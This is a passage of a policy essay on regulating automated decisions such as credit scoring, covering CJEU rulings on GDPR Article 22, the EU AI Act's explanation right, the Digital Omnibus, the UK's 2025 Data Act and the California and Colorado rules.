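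Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that late intervention can do harm. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot app, after both had attracted many users. Some users had come to depend on them, and the bans caused distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were justified but a check before launch would have avoided the dilemma.

Under the original proposal, a developer that wrongly rates its own system as low-risk never has to ask for approval. The 2023 version reduces this problem by borrowing the draft EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Both versions also need capable regulators, but Malgieri and Pasquale describe today's as underfunded and understaffed. They suggest paying for the work with licence fees and starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. They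 acknowledge that someone still has to work out the grounds for refusing a licence and the resources the scheme would need.

### What regulators don't know

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that the law should generally let people try out new technologies and deal with problems as they arise, unless there is a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. Much of his argument is that nobody, including regulators, can predict which uses of a technology will turn out to be valuable. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he applies this view to AI and prefers existing laws, court remedies and voluntary standards to licensing.

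A ban can also harm people who never complain about it. Suppose a legislature in 2010 had forbidden software to process medical letters except for billing. Fifteen years later, that law would have stopped hospitals from using AI to rewrite discharge letters in plain language, a use its drafters had never considered. The patients who lost out would probably not have complained, because most people don't miss a service that has never existed.

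The history of the EU AI Act gives Thierer's argument some support. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as large language models, to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission then asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement mostly gave Brussels more time.

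Lists of banned uses can also miss harmful uses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a Commission review in May 2026 found a possible gap for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators then added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

Lawmakers' failure to foresee a use is a greater problem when a law lists every permitted use than when anyone can apply for a licence. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, a developer with an unforeseen use could submit its own evidence, but it would have to wait for an answer, and the regulator would have to be able to judge the evidence. Under Thierer's approach of permission by default, somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can correct it. People notice when a self-driving car crashes, but a loan applicant may never find out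 that a lender scored them wrongly. The case for permission by default is therefore stronger for AI whose failures are easy to see.

### A right to an explanation

EU law is meant to give objectors more information. The main judgment arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

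An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving a woman "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling was unsure what the company had to tell her, so it asked the CJEU.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a company that assesses a person's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, CJEU press release, 2025). It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Simply handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court reasoned that people need an explanation to use their right to contest a decision.

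A company can still claim that the details are trade secrets. It must then give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The company therefore can't settle the matter by itself, as SCHUFA had tried to do with OQ. Nor may national law automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. But the review may mean another round of proceedings, which few people would go through for a €10 phone contract.

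Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear account of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right that CK used, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took a meaningful part. Because it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, its main effect should be on these mixed decisions. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that the Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Article 86 can help loan applicants, among others.

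It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies to credit scoring. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so it should already be in force. But the 2026 amendments postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list of uses in an annex to the Act, and that credit scoring is on it.

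The postponed rules also include the duty in Article 26 to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Until December 2027, the AI Act may give an applicant a right to an explanation without requiring the notice that would prompt her to ask for one. The GDPR requires notice of solely automated decisions, but this doesn't help her if an employee took a meaningful part in the decision.

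### Whether an explanation is enough

Suppose the lender tells a rejected applicant that it would have accepted her with an income of £28,000. If she earns that much, she has found an error and can contest the refusal. If she earns £22,000, she has learned how to qualify next time but has no obvious ground to challenge the refusal. Computer scientists have built tools that list the changes that would have reversed a decision. Lyons and colleagues cite the criticism that these tools assume the original decision was correct.

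An explanation can also conceal a fault in the decision. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that it would have accepted her if her income had been higher, when it would also have accepted her on her present income if she had lived two streets away. Both statements would be true, and the lender chooses which one to send.

An explanation may misrepresent the software. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) reviews experiments on LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each piece of data contributed to a result. Researchers altered biased systems so that these methods produced innocent-looking explanations while the bias remained. An applicant who relied on such an explanation would conclude she had nothing to contest.

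There is little direct evidence on whether explanations help people to challenge real decisions. Pi points out that most studies with human participants use simplified tasks, from which we can learn little about contesting a decision in real life. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge hypothetical loan decisions. Participants thought the lender had informed applicants more fairly when it gave explanations, and they thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the decision. These ratings don't show whether an explanation would have helped anyone to find a mistake.

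Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, argue that even a good explanation of a decision doesn't show whether the decision followed the rules. They propose that organisations translate their legal duties into precise rules that a computer can check. When someone contests a decision, a reviewer would check it against those rules, using the original data and the version of the software used at the time.

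Lufthansa's automated pricing raised fares by up to 30 per cent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority investigated and cleared the airline. One suitable rule would require the airline to sell all its cheaper seats before it offers more expensive ones. A lender's rule might be that debts older than six years don't count. An applicant could then ask for a check on whether the lender followed the rule, without having to find the error herself.

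The method depends on thorough records. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect it to work best where regulation is clear and mostly concerns the system's own behaviour. A computer can easily check the age of a debt, but a rule that lenders must treat applicants fairly would be much harder to put into code.

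## Article 22 of the GDPR, read as a ban and as a right

Lawyers have read Article 22(1) of the EU's GDPR both as a default ban and as a right of objection. It gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. The word "right" suggests that the rule has no effect until she invokes it, but other parts of the article make more sense if the rule is a ban that firms must obey whether or not anyone complains.

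In December 2023 the CJEU read Article 22 as a ban, in the case of OQ, who had been refused a loan. The European Commission proposed rewriting the article in November 2025, and a year later the EU's institutions had still not agreed on a text. Much of the dispute is now about how widely one of the exceptions applies.

### The rule and its three exceptions

The rule doesn't apply if a loan officer weighs a score together with other evidence and can depart from it. Where it does apply, an organisation may let a machine decide only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. The GDPR's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law might authorise.

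The word "necessary" in the contract exception has caused the most trouble. A lender has to make a decision before it can sign a loan contract, but a human could usually make it. In guidelines of February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators took the strict view that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would be equally effective. Their example of a firm that might pass this test is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and can't practically draw up a shortlist without software. A small lender with 40 applications a week would find it much harder to pass.

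An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person express her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must supply the safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list a minimum.

Even when an exception applies, an organisation may base an automated decision on sensitive data only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of that data, or if the use is necessary for a substantial public interest recognised in law. The organisation must also take suitable measures to protect the person.

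### What a lender must do under each reading

The table sets out a lender's duties under each reading.

| The lender's situation | If Article 22 is a ban | If Article 22 is a right |
|---|---|---|
| No exception applies | A person must take every decision | The software may decide until an applicant objects, and then a person must decide |
| The decision is necessary for a contract | The software may decide, but the applicant can ask for human review | The same, and an objection in advance has no effect |
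| A law authorises the decision | The software may decide, with the safeguards in that law | The same, and an objection in advance has no effect |
| The applicant has explicitly consented | The software may decide, but she can ask for human review | The same, although she could have allowed the decision by staying silent |

The two readings differ in substance only when no exception applies, so the choice between a ban and a right matters less as the exceptions get broader. If a lender can bring all its decisions under the contract exception, neither the lender nor its applicants have much reason to care which reading is correct.

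When no exception applies, a ban requires much more staff time than a right if few people use the right. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and a human decision takes 20 minutes. The lender needs about 333 hours of staff time under a ban, but only a little over three hours under a right that ten applicants use. With the right, it must also keep someone trained and available to do the work.

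If Article 22 is read as a ban, the lender has to match each type of automated decision to an exception before it switches the software on, and keep evidence that the exception applies. If it is read as a right, the lender needs a way to receive objections and take the objectors out of the automated process.

### National laws under the 1995 directive

The ambiguity goes back to the GDPR's predecessor, the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Thouvenin and colleagues trace the Directive's rule on automated decisions to France, which already had a similar rule and insisted on including one. In 1992 the Commission gave its own concern, which was that a human decision-maker may give a machine's output too much weight and abdicate responsibility because the output looks objective and beyond dispute.

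An EU directive sets a goal that each country then writes into its own law. This directive required countries to give every person a right not to be subject to certain kinds of automated decisions. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland implemented it as a ban, the UK as a right to object, and Italy as a combination of the two.

Under the British version, in the Data Protection Act 1998, a person could write to an organisation at any time and require it not to take significant decisions about her by automated means alone. If she had not done so and the organisation took such a decision, it had to tell her as soon as was reasonably practicable. She then had 21 days to ask for a reconsideration or a new decision, and the organisation had another 21 days to say what it would do. Some decisions were exempt, including many that granted what the person had asked for. Italy's data protection code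 of 2003 banned courts and public authorities from assessing someone's conduct solely by automated profiling, and let people object to other decisions of this kind.

These laws look like a natural experiment, since countries tried different designs under the same directive until 2018. A useful comparison would count how many automated decisions people faced in each country, how many were wrong, and how many of those were corrected. Counts of objections and complaints alone would be misleading, because few objections in Britain could mean that people were content or didn't know their rights, and few complaints in Germany could mean that firms obeyed the ban or that nobody checked.

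The labels "ban" and "right" can also mislead. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the German ban covered a credit score only if the lender decided on the score alone, without examining the case further. It did not cover a score that a human used as a basis for the final decision. The British right came with a duty to notify people after a machine had made a decision about them, which many bans lack. A borrower in London might therefore have learned more about her refusal than one in Berlin, even though her protection was weaker on paper.

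Thouvenin and colleagues suspect that the different national laws helped cause the later dispute over Article 22. But they don't think those laws settle it, because the directive deliberately left each country some room to choose.

### The case for a ban

Most scholars who wrote about Article 22 before the CJEU's judgment thought it was a ban. Their best evidence was the exception for explicit consent. If people had to object to automated decisions, anyone who accepted such a decision could say nothing, and their explicit consent would be unnecessary. Thouvenin and colleagues, who read Article 22 as a right, accept that this is a powerful argument. The 1995 directive had no consent exception, so its inclusion in the GDPR could mean that legislators wanted to replace a right with a ban.

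Consent would give a firm very little certainty that an applicant won't object later, because the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time.

The regulators' 2018 guidelines also relied on the purpose of the rule. A ban automatically protects even people who would not know about a right or act on it. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave likewise favoured a ban because it protects people better. However, this argument is about which rule would work better, and a court can use it only if the text allows both readings.

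The regulators found further support in Article 21, the GDPR's general right to object. If legislators had wanted another right to object, Article 21 would have been the natural place for it. Article 21 also requires organisations to bring the right to people's attention explicitly. Article 22 contains no equally clear duty, which would be odd if it created a right that people had to invoke.

The rule on sensitive data also supports reading Article 22 as a ban. It limits the use of such data in decisions that rely on one of the three exceptions. If Article 22 were only a right, the article would impose this limit from the start on a lender with a valid exception, but not on a lender without one until an applicant objected. That result makes little sense, even though the GDPR's general restrictions on sensitive data would still bind both lenders.

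Supporters of a ban also argue that the GDPR should match the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement. That directive requires member states to provide for automated decisions with adverse legal effects "to be prohibited" unless a law authorises them. Thouvenin and colleagues answer that police powers are a special case, because the state can use force, and that legislators who wrote a clear ban in one law and a "right" in the other may have intended the difference. Their answer is somewhat persuasive because both laws date from the same year.

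National courts had also leaned towards reading Article 22 as a ban. Thouvenin and colleagues found three that did so, none of which explained how it had reached that reading. An Austrian court was dealing with software that estimated jobseekers' prospects. The Hague's district court was dealing with SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, and Amsterdam's was dealing with automated deductions from drivers' earnings at the ride-hailing firm Ola.

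### The case for a right

The simplest argument for reading Article 22 as a right is that it uses the word "right". So do the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, and all of the EU's language versions have equal authority. Luca Tosoni, in a detailed 2021 study of the question, and Thouvenin and colleagues both start from this argument. Thouvenin and colleagues add that the wording shouldn't count for too much, because the GDPR contains many drafting errors.

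Article 22 is also in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject". A ban would fit better in the previous chapter, next to the ban on processing sensitive data. The 2018 guidelines counter that the same chapter includes duties for organisations, such as the duty to tell people how their data is used. Thouvenin and colleagues consider this a poor comparison, because those duties exist to help people use their rights.

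The GDPR's drafting history doesn't settle whether Article 22 is a ban or a right. In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a "right to object" to profiling. The final text dropped the word "object", which some scholars took as a sign that people no longer have to act to be protected. But the subject of the provision changed several times during the negotiations, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, went back to wording close to that of the 1995 directive.

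Another argument against reading Article 22 as a ban is based on organisations' duty to tell people about the existence of automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". Tosoni, like Thouvenin and colleagues, argues that requiring a firm to announce something the law forbids would be pointless. A supporter of the ban reading can answer that the duty covers decisions allowed by an exception. Thouvenin and colleagues object that the law should then have referred to Article 22(2), which contains the exceptions, and that a person who has consented must already have received the information.

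Their objection is weaker than the argument from consent. Article 22(1) describes a kind of decision, and a decision that an exception allows is still of that kind, so the cross-reference makes sense under a ban. The notice would also be useful to someone subject to a decision based on a contract or a statute, even if it repeats what a consenting applicant already knows. But it is hard to see what real use the consent exception would have if silence were enough. Thouvenin and colleagues still have good reason to call the article poorly drafted and to blame legislators for leaving such a basic question to scholars and courts.

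The GDPR doesn't explain what the rule is for, so Thouvenin and colleagues consider several possible aims. One is human dignity, on the view that machines shouldn't treat people as objects. They argue that a right serves dignity better than a ban, because the person chooses whether a human or a machine will judge her. Another is better decisions, since policymakers in the 1990s assumed that machines decided worse than people. But software can take in far more information, and humans have biases and get tired. A ban also wouldn't remove discrimination, because human loan officers can discriminate too. As for transparency, they think a duty to explain automated decisions makes sense only if the law allows such decisions.

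The right works well for an applicant who knows that a machine will decide and has a view about it. Anyone else gets the default. If an applicant never learns about the machine, the right gives her no choice in practice and protects her dignity no better than an outright permission would. The point about quality has a similar limit, because software may be better than people on average while a particular lender's software is bad.

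Thouvenin and colleagues gave most weight to the AI Act, then still a proposal, which would have permitted almost all AI systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, subject to conditions. They thought a general ban on automated decisions in the GDPR would contradict this. The final Act undermines their argument. According to its preamble, classifying a system as high-risk doesn't mean its use is lawful under other EU laws, including data protection law. A lender can therefore meet every condition of the AI Act and still need an exception under Article 22.

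### When a credit score is a decision

The CJEU answered whether Article 22 is a ban or a right in a case about a slightly different question. The German court had asked whether calculating OQ's score was already an automated decision under Article 22, because SCHUFA had argued that its customers made the decisions.

This mattered because only SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score. If the only decision was the lender's refusal, OQ could ask the lender to explain the logic behind it, but the lender had just received a number. SCHUFA would have had no duty under the rules on automated decisions to tell her. The CJEU saw a risk that firms could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work this way, leaving a gap in the protection of people such as OQ.

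The CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A score can meet all three conditions. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. This interpretation is broader than the German ruling of 2014, under which only a lender's own decision could count.

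In December 2023, the CJEU concluded in a few lines that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies without anyone having to invoke it. The court acknowledged that the article speaks of a "right" but pointed to the limited list of exceptions, and it didn't work through the arguments about chapter headings and the duty to inform. The reasoning is thin, but the CJEU's interpretation of EU law is final. Since the ruling, a firm that treats an applicant's silence as permission has been taking a serious legal risk.

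Credit agencies now need an exception of their own whenever lenders rely heavily on their scores. Loan applicants usually have no contract with SCHUFA about the scoring. The German court thought that only one provision of Germany's data protection statute could authorise the scoring, and it seriously doubted that the provision was valid. The CJEU replied that a national law can provide the exception only if it also complies with the rest of the GDPR, including the requirement of a legal basis for using the data, and that the German court had to check whether this one did.

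The phrase "draws strongly" is hard to apply in borderline cases. A bank that refuses everyone with a score below 90 clearly draws strongly on the score. It is less clear whether a bank does so if it also looks at income and overrides the score in one case out of ten. The same score could then count as a decision when one bank buys it and only as information when another does. SCHUFA's legal duties would depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not be able to observe.

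### The Commission's rewrite

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several EU laws on data, cookies, AI and cybersecurity. It would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text would have let organisations take automated decisions only in the three existing cases, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions.

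AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The claim about abandoning the ban is debatable, because "allowed only if an exception applies" and "forbidden unless an exception applies" are logically equivalent. The new text would even have dropped the word "right", and with it the best argument that the rule protects people only after they object.

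The second half is correct, because the Commission also proposed to loosen the contract exception. An automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would reverse the strict test in the 2018 guidelines. The test would then be whether the lender needs to make a decision at all, which every lender does before it lends.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants by machine, although it could have employed staff to assess them. The contract exception covers none of these refusals under the strict test, but it could cover all of them under the Commission's test. The safeguards would still let each applicant ask for a human to review the result, but if only ten did so, the other 990 refusals would stand. For contracts, the Commission's test would in practice turn the ban into a right to contest.

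EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, made much the same objection in February. It warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Commission could respond that the strict test makes lenders pay staff to repeat what software does as well or better, and that few applicants benefit. Who is right depends largely on how often the software is wrong and how many of the people affected by its errors ask for a review.

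### The Council's drafts and the wait for Parliament

Both the Council and the European Parliament must agree to a bill of this kind. The Council's first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026, met many of the critics' objections. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it appeared to drop both the changes to the structure of Article 22 and the narrower definition of personal data, which EDRi welcomed.

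However, the looser reading of the contract exception appears in the preamble of a later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May. The preamble restates people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions except under specific conditions, but adds that the fact that a human could also take a decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one. A lender would thus have to compare automated methods with each other, but would not have to consider whether a loan officer could make the decision instead.

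Preambles to EU laws are not binding, but the CJEU uses them to work out what a law is for. If the word "necessary" stayed in Article 22 and this sentence went into the preamble, a lender could cite the sentence against the strict test, and a regulator could answer that the binding text hadn't changed. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), who favours more deregulation, makes a similar criticism of the Council's approach to the whole bill. He argues that the Council trims the law itself, lengthens the preamble and leaves more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations made a reform necessary.

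The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White highlights GDPR changes on pseudonymised data, biometric checks and the training of AI models, but doesn't mention automated decisions. That is some evidence that the Council had left the structure of Article 22 alone. It is weak evidence about the contract exception, because a news summary of a 179-page text could easily omit one sentence in a preamble, even if that sentence would be the most valuable part of the text on Article 22 for lenders.

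Parliament had no position by late October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the bill (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The privacy group noyb judged that 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, would weaken privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council.

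Until the two agree, Article 22 applies as legislators wrote it in 2016 and as the CJEU interpreted it in 2023. The UK inherited the same article but replaced it in February 2026, and no longer has to follow the 2016 text or the CJEU's interpretation.

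## Laws that permit automated decisions and let people challenge them

On 5 February 2026 the UK repealed its version of Article 22 and began to permit most solely automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which rely on the people affected to challenge decisions. California and Colorado have also passed rules that rely on people to opt out or appeal, due to bind businesses from 1 January 2027. China, South Korea and Brazil already let people refuse some automated decisions or ask for a review.

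### What became lawful in the UK

Before February 2026, a British organisation could fully automate a significant decision only under one of Article 22's three exceptions. It can now rely on other legal grounds for using personal data, such as its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides four safeguards. Erskine-Fox points out that the old rule still governs decisions made before the change.

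Borrowers may notice little difference because, as the law firm Slaughter and May observes, people's rights largely carry over from the old law. The main change is that a refused applicant can no longer argue that the lender broke the law by using a machine where an employee could have decided.

The change matters more to organisations that have no contract with the person. Since OQ's case, a credit agency in the EU may need an exception of its own. A British agency can rely on its legitimate interests instead, although it would owe people the safeguards if its score counted as a significant decision. But relying on legitimate interests also gives people the right to object under Article 21, which the UK has kept, along with the pause on processing when someone objects.

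Some automatic refusals may fall outside the new articles. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information. A shop's system that rejects certain payment cards only applies a rule that a human set. A credit score clearly involves an evaluation, but a lender that refuses everyone with an income below £15,000 could argue that its managers made the decision when they chose the figure. If that is right, a refused applicant gets none of the four safeguards, even though nobody looked at her case. The draft also says that designing an automated system does not count as meaningful human involvement, so there will probably be disputes about whether managers set a rule or designed a system.

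### Where the British ban survives

Organisations still may not make a significant decision solely by machine if the decision is based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, unless they meet one of two conditions. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026), this restriction is likely to affect health insurance underwriting, the monitoring of employees' absences and biometric access controls.

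One condition is explicit consent. The decision must be based entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to have processed. Under a literal reading, a lender would fail this test if it obtained consent to use an applicant's health records but also used a credit report to which she had not explicitly consented.

The other condition has two parts. First, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, or a law must require or authorise it. Second, using the sensitive data must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A lender could perhaps satisfy the first part, but wanting a more accurate score would hardly satisfy the second.

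The Act also forbids automated decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a new legal ground for purposes the law has already approved as being in the public interest. An organisation using this ground does not have to weigh its purpose against the effect on people, so the restriction means that a firm relying on legitimate interests to automate a decision must still do that weighing.

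### Four safeguards, from refusal to appeal

Suppose a lender's software refuses an applicant. The lender must give her information about the decision. Under the ICO's draft guidance, it should tell her which factors contributed to the refusal, whether it profiled her, and whether another organisation's data influenced the result, rather than just repeat its general privacy notice. It must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it tells her the outcome.

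The government seems to have thought a general notice could be enough. Its explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allow for "personalised notifications or general notices", provided the information is clear and helps people to use their rights. A general notice would tell a loan applicant that a machine assesses loans, while a personalised one might tell her that an unpaid phone bill from 2023 counted against her, which she could recognise as someone else's. If the courts accepted general notices, many people would have the right to contest a decision but lack the facts they need to do so.

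Next, the lender must let her make representations, which means she can give her view and supply information the software lacked, such as a contract for a new job.

She can then obtain human intervention, which means the lender must have a person review the decision, with a real possibility of changing it. But the ICO's guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, and it introduces most of its points about the reviewer's training, authority and data with "should". A lender that ignored one of these recommendations would not automatically break the law.

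The draft also recommends that organisations track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. This could help people who never complain. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, ten ask for a review, and reviewers overturn eight of those ten refusals, the lender has good reason to check the other 990.

Finally, she can contest the decision, and the lender must have a process for this. The Act does not specify how contesting differs from asking for human intervention, or entitle her to a second reviewer if the first upholds the refusal.

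The lender has the usual month to act on the applicant's request, or three months if the case is complex. Articles 22A to 22D do not require the lender to suspend the decision in the meantime, so she could wait until June for an answer and lose the house she wanted to buy. In another of the ICO's examples, software freezes a customer's bank account on suspicion of fraud. Delay could do more harm there, because the customer may need the money for rent that week.

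### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

The government considered the old rules too complex. According to Travers Smith, it wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles, encourage innovation and make businesses more efficient, while keeping strong safeguards against unfairness and discrimination. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government describing the new rules as a "more permissive framework".

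While the bill was before Parliament, critics replied that it removed people's existing protection against significant decisions by computers, except where sensitive data were involved. They also thought it missed a chance to improve the safeguards and gave ministers too much power to redefine the central terms.

The text firmly supports the complaint about ministers. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. A regulation could provide, for example, that an employee who glances at each score for ten seconds is meaningfully involved, which would put every decision made that way outside the safeguards. The government justifies these powers in its explanatory notes by citing new technologies and changing social expectations.

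Ministers have much narrower power over the safeguards. They can add safeguards, set further requirements for them or rule out measures that are too weak, but they cannot amend the article that lists them. An applicant who is covered therefore has fairly secure rights, but a minister could change whether she is covered.

### What the regulator expects the change to cost

In March 2026 the ICO published a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance*. It covers the effects of the new guidance but leaves out most of the effects of the Act.

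Parliament had already chosen to permit automated decisions, so the ICO could only try to make the safeguards work better. The ICO gives three economic reasons for stepping in: information asymmetry, the fact that faulty systems harm individuals rather than the organisations that run them, and the fact that some people, such as benefit claimants, cannot switch to another provider. It also cites a survey in which 91 per cent of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

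The assessment gives monetary values for very few effects. The ICO estimates that a manager would need three hours and ten minutes to read the guidance once, at a cost of £111, and calls this a lower bound. It lists other costs, such as changing contracts and answering more requests, but does not estimate them. The only business benefit it values is a saving of £4.7 million a year on legal advice. The main table lists this as a benefit of the guidance, but a footnote attributes it to the Act.

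These sums are small. The ICO estimates that about 44,000 British businesses use automated decisions. If each read the guidance once, the total cost would be £4.9 million, slightly more than a year's saving. Businesses should need to do most of the reading only once, but the saving should recur every year, so the guidance could still pay for itself.

Harm to individuals could easily outweigh the £4.7 million saving. If each wrongly refused person lost £2,000, 2,350 refusals would cancel it out. The figure also omits what businesses and customers gain from faster and cheaper decisions, which could be far larger. The ICO expects the guidance to have a net benefit, but that conclusion depends mostly on effects the ICO has not valued.

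The ICO plans to review the guidance after publishing the final version, using its standard framework for measuring the effects of its work. The results will inform a wider review of its AI and biometrics strategy. The monitoring plan contains no baseline and no specific measures, such as how many people ask for human review or how many succeed. That is a missed opportunity, because when a law changes on a known date, its effects can be studied by comparing figures from before and after, provided someone has collected the same figures for both periods. The ICO did not even find a reliable count of the people affected by automated decisions, although it thinks there are millions.

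The regulator's guidance on automated decisions was still unfinished in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and *Technology*, a list on the regulator's website, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026), and its report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming. The Commission will also issue a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will carry more weight because the regulator takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). British lenders have used the new permission for ten months with only draft guidance.

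### California's opt-out and its substitute

California had no general ban on automated decisions to remove, so its rules restrict a practice that was already lawful. The state's privacy regulator adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*).

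California's rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. For a decision to fall outside them, a human must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information and have the authority to make or change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. Significant decisions include those about loans, housing, education, work and health care, according to the National Law Review.

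A business must tell people why it is using the technology before or when it collects their information. They can then opt out, which is a right of objection in the strict sense. An applicant who reads the notice and opts out in time avoids the automated decision.

However, Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* explains that a business need not let people opt out if it lets them appeal the decision to a human reviewer who can overturn it. An applicant in Los Angeles would then be in much the same position as one in London, because the initial decision would be automated and a person would review it only if the applicant asked.

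Many businesses will probably prefer a right of appeal to an opt-out because it needs fewer staff. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a service, the software refuses 400 of them, and 5 per cent of people use whichever right they have. Employees would have to decide 50 applications from scratch under an opt-out, but review only 20 under a right of appeal, because people whom the software accepts have nothing to appeal. The business would also avoid building a second process for applications that bypass the software.

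California's rules also let a business drop the opt-out without offering an appeal in some decisions about hiring, admission to education, and allocating work and pay. The business must use the tool for certain limited purposes, and the tool must work as intended and not unlawfully discriminate. Many bank customers will get neither an opt-out nor an appeal, even though lending is on the list of significant decisions, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial institutions.

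### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. It would have required organisations using high-risk AI to look for problems before anyone complained. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. The AI company x.AI challenged it in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

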